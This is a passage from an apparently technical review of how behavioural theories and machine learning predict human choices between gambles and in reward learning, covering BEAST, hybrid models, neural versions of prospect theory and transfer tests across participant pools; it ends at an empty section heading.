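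Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations (ENO). Someone who wants to predict the next person's choice could use a model, or could observe *n* other people facing the same problem and use their average. The ENO is the *n* at which the two methods are equally accurate. If s² is the variance between people, the average of *n* people has an expected squared error of s²/n with respect to the population's true choice rate, so

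ENO = s² / (the model's mean squared error with respect to the true rate)

Halving a model's error therefore doubles its ENO. Since s² depends on the problems and the people, ENOs are comparable only within one dataset.

| Model | Type | MSE × 100 | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Hybrid | 0.569 | 23.7 |
| 2nd place | Modified BEAST | 0.589 | 22.7 |
| Psychological Forest (baseline) | Hybrid | 0.663 | 19.8 |
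| Revised BEAST (baseline) | Theory | 0.702 | 18.5 |
| 15th place | Modified BEAST | 0.823 | 15.4 |
| 16th place | No behavioural theory | – | 15.2 |

The winner, which Bourgin and colleagues entered, has the same inputs as Psychological Forest but a different algorithm, gradient boosting. It adds 978 small trees one at a time, and each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left. (The network they later pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.48 on the same problems.)

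The runner-up used no machine learning. It was a version of BEAST in which the weights on the best estimate and the imagined outcomes depended on whether the chooser had feedback and could lose money. The winner led it by only 0.020 (95% confidence interval −0.135 to 0.175), so the contest gives no good reason to prefer the hybrid to an improved theory. The only entry without behavioural theory did significantly worse than the winner, but it scored almost the same as the theory-based model just above it, which was not significantly worse than the winner. With 60 test problems, the contest could only distinguish the best entries from the worst.

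In a second track, entrants had data on 30 people's choices in 25 problems each and had to predict the same people's choices in five more. None of the 12 submissions did better than a baseline that predicted each person would behave like the average person, so neither the theory nor the individual's past choices measurably helped. This seriously limits the hybrids' use for learning what a particular person wants, since their good scores are all for population averages.

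### What each kind of input contributes

After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues retrained the winner and Psychological Forest without the insights, and then without the foresight. Each removal made both models worse. They also applied the approach to two older competitions on simple games in which one player either ends the game or lets a second player's choice determine both payoffs. The theory for these games is a mixture of seven strategies, such as maximizing the joint payoff or minimizing the difference between the players. They used each strategy's prediction as an insight and the mixture's prediction as the foresight.

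| MSE × 100 | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 0.853 | 0.415 |
| Forest with payoffs and foresight | 0.985 | 0.735 |
| Forest with payoffs and insights | 0.768 | 0.462 |
| Forest with all three | 0.693 | 0.400 |

Both inputs helped again, though here the insights clearly mattered more. A forest that had the theory's prediction and the raw payoffs, but no insights, did worse than the theory alone. This may be because each split in a tree considers only a random third of the inputs, so many splits had to use raw payoffs. At least with 120 training games, giving a learning algorithm a good prediction does not guarantee that it will use it well.

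The quality of the theory's predictions also matters. Plonsky and colleagues added two other theories to their comparison of BEAST and prospect theory on 48 test problems. They also tried each theory's predictions as the only psychological input to a random forest.

| Theory | MSE alone | MSE as foresight | ENO as foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with noisy choice | 0.0198 | 0.0190 | 7.57 |
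| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 | 6.13 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 | 3.72 |

In decision by sampling, people tally simple comparisons with remembered amounts and probabilities. In the priority heuristic, they compare the worst outcomes first and make further comparisons only if those are similar. The forest greatly improves theories that predict all-or-nothing choices, because it can learn what choice rate tends to go with each prediction. It improves prospect theory with noisy choice only a little, leaving its ENO at less than half of BEAST's. A foresight can be useful even if it is wrong. Plonsky and colleagues point out that a tree could use one minus BEAST's prediction just as well, because the number only has to separate problems on which people behave differently.

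The fitted version of prospect theory has a loss aversion of 1.14, about half of Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, and a response sensitivity of 0.25. With these parameters and a slightly different weighting curve, it predicts that 91% of people accept the 150/100 gamble, whereas the 1992 parameters with a sensitivity of 0.1 gave 8%. The fit is to average choice rates, so 1.14 need not be any individual's loss aversion. Still, anyone who treated the parameter as a measure of how much people dislike losing would draw very different conclusions from the two experiments.

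BEAST's advantage over prospect theory depends on the problems. An earlier comparison of 58 models favoured a version of cumulative prospect theory, but it left out BEAST, which is hard to fit because its predictions come from simulation. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, added BEAST to the same comparison and found that prospect theory does best on problems designed by researchers, while BEAST matches or beats it at predicting new people's choices on random problems. CPC18 also used random test problems and required entrants to predict the choices of new people. A modeller working with hand-picked problems might do better using a different theory's predictions as inputs.

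### Larger datasets and gambles in words

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, call the winning model BEAST-GB (GB stands for gradient boosting) and test it on two large datasets. They report that it predicts more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicts choices in new experimental settings better than simply assuming that people will behave as they did in another setting.

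The result for large datasets differs from the result for pretraining, where BEAST made almost no difference to accuracy once a network was trained on human choices in ten thousand problems. This is probably because pretraining only sets the network's initial weights, which later training can overwrite, while an input remains available for every prediction.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* includes a smaller test on choices13k. After training on 935 problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, BEAST-GB had an MSE of about 0.0094 on 104 others, slightly better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o's 0.0104.

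The ranking reversed when participants read descriptions in words. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities to compute a prediction, so its predictions couldn't be used as inputs. Instead, a language model read each pair of descriptions and judged which option was better in a particular respect, such as its worst case, and a regression predicted choices from these judgments. Its MSE was 0.0395, against 0.0121 for GPT-4o fine-tuned on the descriptions themselves. Part of the gap may arise because the judgments record which option has the better worst case but not how much better it is. But the wording also influences choice in ways that BEAST's mechanisms don't cover. For example, a description can make a sure payoff of 1 sound appealingly steady next to a gamble that never pays less than 2, and a reader who has only the words may sensibly choose the sure payoff.

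### Whether BEAST explains the hybrid's predictions

The CPC18 winner, a hybrid with 978 trees and 38 inputs, is too complex for a person to understand by reading its trees. Plonsky and colleagues propose using BEAST to explain its predictions. The two models' predictions correlate at 0.963, so BEAST's main mechanisms, expected value and the chance of regret, can explain almost every prediction the hybrid makes.

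A correlation of 0.963 means that BEAST's predictions account for about 93% of the variance in the hybrid's predictions. The remaining 7% is where the learning algorithm departs from a rescaled BEAST, and it presumably includes much of what makes the hybrid more accurate. The proposed explanation therefore doesn't cover the corrections that justified adding machine learning. A high correlation also doesn't show that two models work alike, because any two accurate models of the same choices will correlate strongly, whatever their mechanisms.

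BEAST itself also leaves much unexplained. Agassi and Plonsky concede that its sensitivity to expected value, the most important mechanism in *Psychological Forest*, was added to fit the data and is hard to justify from the theory behind the sampling tools. Its parameters describe a population and don't estimate any actual person's bias. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the values for CPC18, in which each simulated chooser's β is a random number between 0 and 2.6, so about half of all imagined outcomes come from the biased tools before any feedback. BEAST also uses the same unbiased draws to represent two different reasons for picking the option that usually pays more. The person may want to avoid regret, which would be a preference, or may be judging the gamble from too few imagined outcomes, which would be an error.

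### Learning BEAST's own parameters

Another way to keep the explanation is to improve BEAST itself with machine learning. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, requires the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. The original BEAST doesn't provide this because it simulates choosers who make discrete random draws. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, 2024) rewrites BEAST as a differentiable function, AS-BEAST, so that gradient descent can learn its parameters directly from choices.

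On the largest public dataset of choices under uncertainty, Shoshan and colleagues found that AS-BEAST predicts better than the original BEAST and about as well as deep neural networks. This suggests that BEAST can capture much of what a flexible network learns from these data when BEAST's parameters are free to adapt. AS-BEAST's predictions also come from the theory's own mechanisms, so researchers can explain them without relying on a correlation with a second model. The learned parameters could still be a poor guide to those mechanisms if very different values predicted the choices equally well.

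## Networks confined to the form of a decision theory

Shoshan and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust BEAST's parameters but did not change its mechanisms. A network can also learn an entire function inside a theory, such as the utility curve, while the formula that combines utilities with probabilities stays fixed. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built models of this kind for a range of theories, from expected utility to a network with no theory in it. They call these models differentiable decision theories, because gradient descent can train the whole model on human choices.

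Researchers built these networks mainly to test theories. They treat each theory as constraints on how choices can depend on payoffs and probabilities, and training looks for the best model that obeys those constraints. If a model without one of the constraints predicts new problems better, the constraint is probably false, and no other curve that obeys it would have predicted as well.

Training these networks takes a lot of data. Peterson and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in choices13k that stated every probability and gave participants feedback, more than thirty times as many as any earlier dataset had. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and averaged the results of 50 runs.

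### How a learned curve sits inside a theory

In neural expected utility, a small network, u, takes a payoff and returns its utility. The model applies the same network to both gambles in every problem, so a payoff of 26 has the same utility in all of them. The rest is ordinary expected utility theory with the logistic choice rule, so training adjusts only u and the response sensitivity s. When the model predicts too few choices of A, a training step changes u to raise the utilities of A's payoffs relative to B's, weighting each payoff by its probability. After training, a researcher can plot the utility u assigns to each payoff, and this plot shows everything the model has learned except s.

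Neural prospect theory adds a second small network, π, which turns each stated probability into a weight. *A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory*, a set of course slides from New York University, reproduces a problem from the dataset that shows what difference this can make. Gamble A pays 26 with probability 0.95 and loses 1 with probability 0.05. Gamble B pays 21 with probability 0.95 and 23 with probability 0.05. The 15 people given this problem chose B 63% of the time, although A pays 3.55 more on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the hand-written theories value the gambles as follows.

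| Theory | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 24.65 | 21.10 |
| Expected utility, with the 1992 value function as u | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Prospect theory, weighting each probability separately | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 13.7 | 14.7 |

With this value function, B has the higher value only if the 5% chance of losing 1 gets a weight above 5%. But B would also have the higher value under a utility function that is almost flat above 20, without any probability weighting. Changes in utility and weighting can partly have the same effect, so one problem can't show which of them explains a preference for B. A network trained on thousands of problems has to fit them all with one utility curve and one weighting curve.

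### Dropping one constraint at a time

Peterson and colleagues report preference accuracy, the share of problems on which the model and the majority of people favour the same gamble. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) later refitted all the models on the same 9,831 problems. The last column shows the errors from that refit.

| Model | Formula | What the model no longer assumes | Preference accuracy | MSE × 100 |
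|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ | Utility is proportional to money | 81.41% | 2.215 |
| Neural cumulative prospect theory | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) · (cumulative weight of xᵢ) | People use probabilities as stated | – | 2.145 |
| Neural prospect theory | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ) | People use probabilities as stated | 82.33% | 2.064 |
| Value-based | V(A) = f(all payoffs and probabilities of A) | Value is a sum of utilities times weights | – | 1.921 |
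| Context-dependent | P(choose A) = g(all payoffs and probabilities of A and B) | Each gamble has a value of its own | 84.81% | 1.344 |

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that comparing neural expected utility with neural prospect theory isolates what probability weighting adds to prediction, without assuming a formula for the weights. On these problems it adds less than one percentage point of accuracy and reduces the error by 7%, which is surprisingly little given how central the idea is to prospect theory.

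Cumulative prospect theory does not fit neatly into the sequence. Its separate weighting curves for gains and losses give it some extra freedom, but unlike neural prospect theory, it can't favour a stochastically dominated gamble, one that offers no better chance of reaching any given amount and a worse chance of reaching some. It predicted better than neural prospect theory with as little data as earlier experiments provided, and Peterson and colleagues think this accounts for its popularity. With the full dataset, it did slightly worse.

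A value-based model can use any function f of a single gamble. For example, it could penalize a gamble for having many outcomes or for containing any loss. Peterson and colleagues found that such a model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. In Seror's refit, the two improvements were about the same size.

By far the largest gain comes from giving the network both gambles at once. The context-dependent model, an ordinary unconstrained network, has 30% lower error than the value-based model. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value people assign to a gamble depends on the gamble it is compared with.

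Preference accuracy understates the unconstrained network's gain over neural expected utility. The share of problems on which the model predicts the wrong majority choice falls by less than a fifth, from 18.6% to 15.2%, while the squared error falls by 39%. So most of the improvement is in predicting how large the majority is. On another problem from the slides, 22% of choices went to gamble B, and predictions of 45% and 22% would both count as accurate.

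The flexible models need more data than the hand-written ones. Neural expected utility overtook every hand-written utility formula when trained on about a quarter of the problems, and neural prospect theory did the same with a fifth. BEAST predicted best when data were scarce but fell behind the unconstrained network with more. None of 21 other published theories, including several in which a gamble's value depends on context, did better than prospect theory on these problems. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may be simple partly because psychologists have had so little data to fit them to.

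### The shape of the learned curves

The network learned a utility curve much like those theorists had proposed, flattening as amounts grow and treating gains and losses differently. Its weighting curve overweights medium and low probabilities, but far less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the weaker distortion partly to the range of problems, which was much wider than in classic studies. Feedback may be another reason, because participants received it on all 9,831 problems and it tends to make people underweight rare events.

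A short formula can do about as well as the learned curves. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applied symbolic regression, an automated search for compact formulas, to 8,931 problems from choices13k. The search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory reached a preference accuracy of 82.4%, about the same as the network's. So the theorists' choice of curves did not limit prospect theory's accuracy. The best formula kept power functions for both utility and weighting but compared the gambles asymmetrically, through the advantage each has over the other. It therefore also departs from the idea that people value each gamble separately and then compare the totals.

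### What kind of context matters

An unconstrained network shows that context matters but not how. To find out, Peterson and colleagues went back to the formula of prospect theory and let its two curves vary with the problem:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁) · π(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are any extra information given to the utility and weighting curves, respectively. Predictions barely improved when c₁ contained only the other payoffs of the same gamble, but improved markedly when it contained the payoffs of both gambles. Letting the weighting curve depend on all the probabilities improved them a little more. Sums of utilities times weights therefore still seem to roughly describe people's choices, provided that the utilities can depend on the payoffs of both gambles.

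Giving both curves all the information about both gambles produced no further improvement. This model includes the more limited ones as special cases, so in principle it can't do worse. Peterson and colleagues think it fell short because it has twice as many parameters as the unconstrained network. The lack of improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the extra information is irrelevant, since the model may have had too few examples to learn from.

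### The mixture of theories

Curves that can change in any way with the problem are hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked at where the unconstrained network had the greatest advantage over the classic theories. The largest differences were in problems where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and in problems that set likely losses against high uncertainty. This suggested that people use different strategies for different problems, and it led to the mixture of theories, which has just two utility functions and two weighting functions:

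u(x) = m · u₁(x) + (1 − m) · u₂(x)

π(p) = k · π₁(p) + (1 − k) · π₂(p)

Two further networks look at both gambles and set m and k, each between 0 and 1. Training fits all the parts together. If one gamble is dominated, the model skips these formulas and predicts a fixed, learned probability that people will choose it anyway. (Thomas and colleagues put such choices down to noisy decisions by the online workers.)

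The model learned its four curves without preset shapes, and they came out close to the classic ones. One utility function is symmetric for gains and losses, and the other is loss-averse. One weighting function is a straight line, as in expected utility theory, and the other overweights low probabilities about as strongly as the older experiments suggest. The milder curve in neural prospect theory may therefore be a compromise between problems in which people distort small probabilities and problems in which they don't.

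The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of the payoffs best predict which utility function the model uses. The smallest payoff and the number of losses best predict which weighting function it uses. Mixing the utility functions matters more for accuracy than any other effect of context. A version whose mixing networks received only the payoffs as input performed about as well as the full model.

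The mixture of theories has a preference accuracy of 84.15%, close to the unconstrained network's 84.81%, and needs less data. In Seror's refit its error is 1.139, well below the unconstrained network's 1.344. An unconstrained network could in principle learn to match the mixture exactly, so its higher error must mean that 9,000 problems were too few, or the training too crude, to find the best function. Peterson and colleagues present the unconstrained network's accuracy as an estimate of the best that any theory could do. That estimate was low, since Seror reached an error of 0.96 with gradient-boosted trees given summary statistics of the gambles, such as their averages and spreads.

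Peterson and colleagues also adapted the model to individuals by fine-tuning it on some of each participant's choices. It predicted the rest of that person's choices with an MSE of 0.058, a modest improvement of about 8% over the 0.063 of the best hand-written form of prospect theory, fine-tuned the same way. Because fine-tuning adjusts many weights, it produces a slightly different network for each person rather than a single number for loss aversion.

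The theory inside the mixture may do little to confine it. Seror tested this by scrambling the data, so that each problem received the choice rate of some other problem, and retraining the models. Such data contain no pattern to learn, so a tightly constrained model should do no better on them than a constant guess. Yet the mixture of theories fitted the scrambled training data with only about a fifth of the constant guess's error. Its good scores on held-out problems still stand, because memorizing training data doesn't help there. But the mixing networks are evidently flexible enough to fit almost anything, and they contribute more to the model's predictions than the four simple curves suggest.

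### Utility that depends on the other option

In expected utility theory, the utility of winning 150 depends only on the person and the amount, but in the mixture of theories it also depends on the other gamble. Suppose for simplicity that u₁ takes payoffs at face value, u₂ doubles every loss, and people use probabilities as stated. An even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 then has a value of 25 if m is 1, zero if m is 0.5, and −25 if m is 0. The same person's loss aversion could be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the other gamble.

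Context-dependent values make it harder to infer what people want. If each gamble has one value, the values rank all gambles, and an adviser can use that ranking to recommend an option the person has never considered. Values that depend on context may not produce a ranking. A person could choose A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case their choices don't determine which of the three they like best.

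A utility that shifts can be explained in several ways. Someone may mind a loss more when the alternative was safe, because they would blame themselves for having gambled. The alternative is then part of what they care about, and the shift reflects a preference. Or a gain of 20 may look small next to a gain of 90, in which case the shift is an error of perception that an adviser should correct for.

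Another possibility is that utilities don't shift at all. The value-based model assumes both stable values and a logistic choice rule with the same sensitivity for every problem. Together, these assumptions imply that the odds of choosing one option over another multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. If people choose more erratically when a comparison is complicated, this prediction fails even if they always value each gamble the same way. A context-dependent utility function can imitate such variation, since doubling every utility in a problem has the same effect on the prediction as doubling the sensitivity s. This explanation would also fit the finding that context mostly improves predictions of how large the majority is.

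Averaging over people can produce the same pattern. For example, half of a population might choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, while the other half is indifferent among all three. Both halves obey the value-based model exactly, and the first half chooses A over C 99% of the time. The population averages are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C, and 74% for A over C, but given the first two averages, the model requires 84% for the third. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the value of A depends on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues repeated their study with new participants on 1,000 problems and found similar results when they evaluated the models on individuals, so averaging is unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

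It isn't clear that predicting these choices requires a utility function. Seror's own model has none. It consists of twelve fixed rules, each of which picks a gamble or abstains, and a formula that sets each rule's weight in a given problem. In the 26-or-21 problem, the rules that compare the worst outcomes and the midpoints between best and worst pick B, while those that compare the best outcomes and the most likely outcomes pick A. The predicted share choosing B is the total weight of the rules that pick B divided by the total weight of the rules that don't abstain. This model has an error of 1.168, against 1.139 for the mixture of theories, and it predicts better than the mixture when both are trained on less than about 70% of the training data. Two of its rules pick the left or the right gamble regardless of content, and without them the error rises to 2.01. Still, the two models predict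 almost equally well, although they describe the mind very differently and only the mixture of theories includes utilities.

### Replacing the parts of a learning model

The same method can test theories about how people learn from rewards. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a person learns the value of each option by trying it. The standard model keeps one number per option, Q, an estimate of the reward that option will bring. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's estimate part of the way towards the reward r:

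new Q = old Q + α · (r − old Q)

If a person expects an option to pay 50 and it pays 70, a learning rate α of 0.3 raises their estimate to 56. A softmax rule, which extends the logistic rule to more than two options, then turns the estimates into choice probabilities.

Eckstein and colleagues recruited participants online for a task with four options. Each option was worth between 1 and 100 points, and its payoff drifted over time. A block lasted 150 trials, and every participant got a new payoff schedule in every block. The final dataset has 862 people, 4,134 blocks and 617,871 choices. Eckstein and colleagues trained the models on data from 80% of the people, used another 10% to choose settings such as network size, and tested on the remaining 10%.

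The researchers started from the best of many hand-written models. This model learns from rewards, and its estimates for unchosen options fade back towards their starting value. A separate component raises or lowers the probability of repeating the last action, regardless of the reward it brought. The researchers then replaced the model's equations with small neural networks and gave those networks progressively more information.

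| Model | What can affect the new estimate for the chosen option | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its reward and old estimate, through a fixed linear equation | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Its reward and old estimate, through any function | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The same, plus the estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Its reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
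| Unconstrained recurrent network | No separate estimates; all past actions and rewards together | 68.3% |

Predictive accuracy here is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. Guessing would score 25%.

RL-ANN could have learned any rule for combining a reward with an old estimate, but the rule it learned was nearly linear and predicted no better than the textbook equation, as the tiny difference between the top two rows shows. The equation was evidently adequate. The model was limited by storing only a single number per option, which discards too much of the past.

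Memory-ANN separates memory from value. Its reward network carries a set of internal numbers from trial to trial, which don't influence choice directly but change how the network turns the next reward into an estimate. The network no longer uses the old estimate for the chosen option. Eckstein and colleagues found that, in the trained network, some of the internal numbers tracked the last few rewards and others tracked the whole history. The most important one controlled how sharply the network distinguished large rewards from small ones. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although the network wasn't trained on response times.

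The model still has a lot of structure. For instance, it treats all four options alike and handles rewards separately from actions before adding the results. Removing these restrictions didn't improve its predictions.

Simulated behaviour confirms the importance of memory. When people have chosen the same option twice and just received 60 points, they are more likely to choose it again if the previous reward was 40 than if it was 80, as though they expected the rise to continue. The standard model predicts the opposite, because a higher past reward raises its running estimate. RL-ANN also gets the direction wrong, while Context-ANN and Memory-ANN get it right. People repeated an action for an average of 6.9 trials in a row, compared with 4.5 for RL-ANN and 7.5 for Memory-ANN. The Memory-ANN figure doesn't differ significantly from the human one.

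An important weakness of the memory result is that some of what looks like richer memory could be the network adjusting to differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone, and a network with memory can use someone's earlier choices to infer what that person is like. After further analyses, they concluded that this doesn't explain their main results, but they accept that it may contribute.

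The same problem affects the learned curves, whose shapes depend on the rest of the model even when they are easy to read. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive and Interpretable*, had tried the method on an older dataset with only three payoff schedules. Oddly, the network that replaced the basic update equation left low estimates unchanged, however large the reward. They caution that the curve might merge two groups, inattentive people who earned little and hardly reacted to rewards, and attentive people who did well and reacted strongly. They also warn that when a model lacks a mechanism, its other parts will be distorted to compensate. The 2023 network had no component for forgetting or for repeating actions. In the 2026 study, which had both components and more varied data, the learned update was almost a straight line. Likewise, the weighting curve in neural prospect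 theory became steeper at low probabilities once the mixture of theories could vary it between problems.

### What a comparison of fits can rule out

The RL-ANN results show that no rule for updating one number per option from the latest reward will predict these people's choices as well as a model with a richer memory, as long as the rest of the model stays the same. The comparison between value-based and context-dependent networks supports the same conclusion about theories that give each gamble a fixed value and apply one logistic rule to the difference. Economists and psychologists have rarely been able to reject whole families of theories at once.

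But rejecting a model doesn't show which of its assumptions is wrong. The value-based model could have failed because values aren't stable, because noise isn't constant, or because one model doesn't fit everybody. Relaxing one assumption at a time can identify the cause, but this is hard when a flexible utility function can also fit the effects of changes in noise.

Passing such a test does not show that a component represents a preference. The loss-averse curve in the mixture of theories would predict choices equally well whether people hated losing or briefly overestimated how much a loss would hurt. Eckstein and colleagues' model has a component for repeating the last action regardless of reward, which also improves prediction. This repetition could be a habit that loses people points, or it could be a sensible way to save effort, since participants earned £12 an hour however many points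 they won.

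## What transfer tests and model dissection reveal about the fitted networks

Peterson and colleagues compared their networks on choices made by online workers, and they recruited the new participants in their follow-up from another online service, Prolific. A network that predicts these people's choices well may have learned how people choose between gambles, or only how they get through a short paid task on a website. Testing it on held-out problems from the same source can't show which. Thomas and colleagues therefore ran transfer tests, in which a model trained on one dataset predicts choices in another.

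### Students and online workers

The table shows errors on test problems (MSE × 100) from the two student datasets, CPC15 and CPC18, and from the online one, choices13k.

| Model | Trained on | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological features | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
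| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| The same network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network | choices13k | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

The network tuned on CPC15 is typically off by 7 percentage points when predicting students' choice rates and by 17 when predicting online workers'. Transfer in the other direction is also poor, even though choices13k has almost ninety times as many problems as CPC15, drawn from the same space. If the two groups chose alike, the larger dataset should have produced the better model of both. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on choices13k predict choices on new problems from that dataset well, and quite different algorithms show the same drop. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the two groups behaved differently.

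Pretraining on BEAST helps a network trained on choices13k more when it is tested on other datasets. It lowers the network's error by 0.30 on choices13k, 0.56 on CPC15 and 0.82 on CPC18. This is partly because Erev and colleagues fitted BEAST to students' choices, so pretraining provides some information about students that the online data lack.

### Dominated gambles

Few problems appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions instead of the two groups' answers. They gave both networks the choices13k problems and looked for features that predicted the gap between their predictions. In a linear regression, the raw payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variance in this gap. Simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and the features from *Psychological Forest* raised it to 58%. The most informative features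 all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one was clearly better, the network trained on students predicted that a large majority would choose it, while the network trained on online workers predicted a smaller majority.

Stochastic dominance is the extreme case. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, gamble A pays 12, 14 or 96 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and gamble B pays 12, 90 or 96 with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. A dominates B because it is more likely to pay at least 14, more likely to pay at least 96, and no less likely to reach any other amount, so someone who cares only about the money has no reason to pick B.

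One gamble dominates the other in 16% of the choices13k problems. When one gamble dominates, 95% of the choice rates for it lie between 0.84 and 1.00 in CPC15, and between 0.62 and 0.97 in choices13k. Fewer people faced each problem in choices13k, which spreads the rates out, but smaller groups should also be unanimous more often, and unanimous choices are rare in the online choices13k data.

### A model of guessing and noise

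Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers chose more randomly. To test this, they took the network tuned on students and added two parameters. A share g of people guess, and everyone else chooses as the students did but less reliably. If p is the original network's prediction, the new prediction is:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−f · L))

new prediction = (1 − g) · p₁ + g · 0.5

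L is the log-odds of the choice. In the logistic choice rule, L equals the response sensitivity times the difference in value, so a factor f below 1 has the same effect as lowering the sensitivity without changing the values. The estimates were g = 0.276 and f = 0.62.

If the original network predicts that 95% of people will take the better gamble, the odds are 19 to 1 and L is 2.94. Multiplying by f gives 1.84, or a probability of 86%. Mixing in the guessers gives 0.724 × 0.86 + 0.276 × 0.5, or about 76%. The same calculation turns the students' range for dominated gambles, 0.84 to 1.00, into 0.67 to 0.86, which is near the middle of the range for online workers.

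Adding the two noise parameters, g and f, reduces the error on the choices13k training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, and on the test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. The best network trained directly on choices13k has an error of 1.00 on the same test problems, so the noise model closes about 70% of the gap. Thomas and colleagues estimated g and f from choices13k, so this is not a pure transfer test, but two parameters can hardly overfit ten thousand problems. Applying the same noise to CPC15 raises the error from 0.53 to 1.43, so the extra randomness is specific to the online data and not a general feature of risky choice.

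Some of the behaviour that the flexible networks learned from choices13k was therefore probably inattention. This includes the fixed probability that the mixture of theories assigns to people taking a dominated gamble. The inattention was not visible in the network's thousands of weights, whereas g and f describe much of the difference in terms anyone can check. Inattention can also make strong preferences look mild when they are inferred from choices. A 76% majority here could come from a group in which everyone who paid attention strongly preferred the same gamble.

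The data contain only average choice rates, which would be the same whether 27.6% of workers always guessed or every worker guessed on 27.6% of the problems. Choosing a dominated gamble can also be a systematic error, which random noise does not describe. A chooser who treats all outcomes as equally likely, as one of BEAST's sampling tools does, would value B in the example at 66 and A at 41. The noise model also leaves about a quarter of the variance in the choices13k network's predictions unexplained.

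Thomas and colleagues also question the laboratory as a standard, citing evidence that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions and that Mechanical Turk workers did better than they did on one attention check. The experiments also differed in ways other than who took part, such as pay. Students earned 45 shekels on average in CPC15 and the online workers earned much less, so a quick guess may have been a sensible use of the workers' time.

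### Why automatic attribution missed the explanation

Researchers often try to explain a network with attribution methods, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. Thomas and colleagues applied a popular one, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), to the gap between the two networks. For each problem, SHAP assigns each input a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that problem's gap and the average gap.

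The SHAP results highlighted the six payoffs and probabilities that describe the gambles, mostly when those numbers were large. This was accurate but unhelpful, because dominance is a relation among all the payoffs and probabilities, and SHAP can only assign credit to one input at a time. When Thomas and colleagues tried to reconstruct the psychological features from the SHAP values, linear regressions recovered between 14% and 54% of the variance in each. The SHAP values therefore contained some of the information, but nobody would have found dominance by looking at them. The researchers found the explanation because they already knew the concept and had reason to expect noisier choices online.

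### New people and new gambles

The table gives little evidence that theories transfer better than flexible algorithms, even though theories have less room to absorb the peculiarities of one dataset. BEAST's error on choices13k is 2.53, nearly as high as the network's 2.77.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. It compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, at predicting certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given gamble. Within a single group, the flexible algorithms usually predicted slightly better. To measure transfer, the researchers trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved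 when fitted directly to the new group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to the new group.

In the easiest transfers (the 5th percentile), prospect theory and the random forest both had a ratio of 1.02. In the hardest (the 95th percentile), the ratio was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest, so the theory was much less likely to fail badly. This advantage disappeared when Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had faced the same gambles, because the flexible algorithms had trouble with new gambles rather than new people.

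That fits the results of Thomas and colleagues, whose datasets share a problem space but differ in participants and conditions. A theory's structure can help predict choices between untried gambles, but not how attentive the next group of participants will be. Neither study tested all the relevant models, though. Andrews and colleagues included no neural networks or hybrids. Plonsky and colleagues report that their hybrid, BEAST-GB, does generalize across experimental contexts.

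### Removing inputs from a network

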